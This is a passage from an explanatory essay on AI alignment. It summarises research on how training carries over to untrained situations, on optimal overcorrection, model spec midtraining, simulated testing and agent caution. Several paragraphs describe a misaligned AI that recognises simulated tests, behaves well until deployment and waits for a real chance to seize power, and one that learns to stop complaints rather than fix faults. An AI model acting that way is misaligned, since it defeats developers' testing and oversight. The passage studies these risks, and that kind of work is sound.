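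In a hypothetical example, an agent handles four equally common tasks and takes one unit too much risk in each. Losses are squared errors, the old and new biases count equally, and the bias has to be the same in every task. The trainer can train the agent on only one task. If the prescribed action there is exactly right, the agent's bias in the other three falls from 1 to 0.75, and the trainer's total loss falls from 4 to about 1.69. If the trainer instead prescribes half a unit too little risk, the bias in the other three falls further, to 0.625. The trained task now has a small loss, but the total is lower, at about 1.42. Gao and Wolitzky find that optimal training involves this kind of overcorrection.

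Choosing carefully which states to correct helps when the trainer knows that biases in different states move together. Suppose one of four tasks has an independent bias of 1.1, and the other three share a bias of 1. A greedy trainer corrects the task with the largest error, which leaves a loss of 3. Correcting one of the three linked tasks instead lowers the bias in the other two to about 0.67 and leaves a loss of about 2.1. However, Gao and Wolitzky show that the greedy choice is approximately optimal when the trainer can reach only a small share of all states, although overcorrection is still essential.

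Carry-over has no value if any pattern of bias is possible, because the agent can then come to prefer the prescribed action in the trained state and keep its old bias everywhere else. Gao and Wolitzky get the same result for a trainer who doesn't know which patterns are possible and plans for the worst case, as long as full alignment is possible. Such a trainer should simply correct the states where errors do the most harm.

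With a more pessimistic objective, correcting too little or not training at all may be best. Suppose an agent can move its excess risk between two tasks but not reduce the total. It starts with one unit too much in each, for a loss of 2. Fully correcting the first task raises the bias in the second to 1.5 and the loss to 2.25, while reducing the first task's excess to 0.6 gives a loss of 1.8. Full correction would do more damage with a more flexible agent, raising the loss to 3.24 if the second task's bias were 80% new and 20% old instead of an equal average of the two. Flexible preferences help the trainer when the possible biases are known and include full alignment, but can otherwise be harmful.

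Situations that developers can't rehearse are untrained states in this model, so the outcome there depends on how the system's preferences in those states are linked to those it shows in training. The worst-case result means that a trainer who knows nothing about these links can't count on them. Training can still carry over in practice, because a neural network uses the same weights in every situation, and training on one task clearly affects others. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using learning theory. It represents the intended goal as a family of partial requirements and analyzes how many of them a learner must see to do well on the others. Any guarantee depends on assumptions connecting the observed requirements to the unobserved ones.

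Developers may be able to change those links. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on synthetic documents about their *model spec*, a description of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the spec in the documents. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. So when training examples leave a goal open, written explanations can influence which goal a model learns, without anyone having to stage the situations they describe. These results don't establish whether that influence would hold when a model has a real opportunity to seize power, which developers can't test directly.

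### Simulation, stronger adversaries and caution

Simulators and learned world models can reproduce some dangerous situations for training. For example, developers can give an agent the chance to steal a fortune from a simulated bank. Lampinen's high-stakes tasks were also simulations. Carlsmith thinks such fake opportunities would solve much of the problem if they worked in general, but he worries that a system smarter than its testers would recognize the fake and wait for a real opportunity. Some situations, such as a world transformed by new technology, may also be much harder to fake than to recognize as fake. Developers might avoid these difficulties by directly altering the system's internal representation of the world, but he doesn't think they can rely on this.

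*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies this problem with a model in which the developer can't punish an agent or restrict its actions, but can run simulated tests before deciding whether to deploy it. A misaligned agent that recognizes the tests can behave well until they are over. If it can't tell them from the real task, misbehaving might keep it from being deployed. An agent that has learned the wrong goal but isn't hiding it is easier to catch. The CoinRun agent, for example, runs past the coin in a test as readily as anywhere else. Simulation should help more with ordinary goal misgeneralization than with deliberate deception, as long as the simulator includes the feature that distinguishes the intended goal from the learned one.

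A stronger adversary can find rarer cases in a simulator, as it did for Abdel Sadek and colleagues, if the simulator can produce those cases and reward them correctly. Carlsmith sees no fundamental barrier to a very intensive search for safe inputs on which a system misbehaves, especially if AI systems do much of the work. But he warns that correcting each failure could keep producing new ones elsewhere. Developers would at least learn from this that the system hadn't learned what they intended.

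An agent that keeps several hypotheses about its goal may not need training on the exact situation. If the landlord's system is unsure whether its job is to fix faults or to stop complaints, it can repair the boiler, which serves both goals, and ask before removing the complaint form, which would only stop complaints. Nobody has to reward that choice in training. This works only if the intended goal is among the hypotheses and the agent recognizes that they conflict. Trinh and colleagues tested agents in CoinRun that asked for help when uncertain, but the agents mostly asked after they had already passed the coin.

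Current training may also discourage caution. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the reward signal that teaches a model to agree with its user also teaches it to go ahead with a task when the conditions for doing so safely aren't met. Developers would have to reward pausing as well, and accept that a cautious agent will sometimes stop unnecessarily. If a question is too hard for any person to judge, the agent gains nothing by asking and can only hold back.
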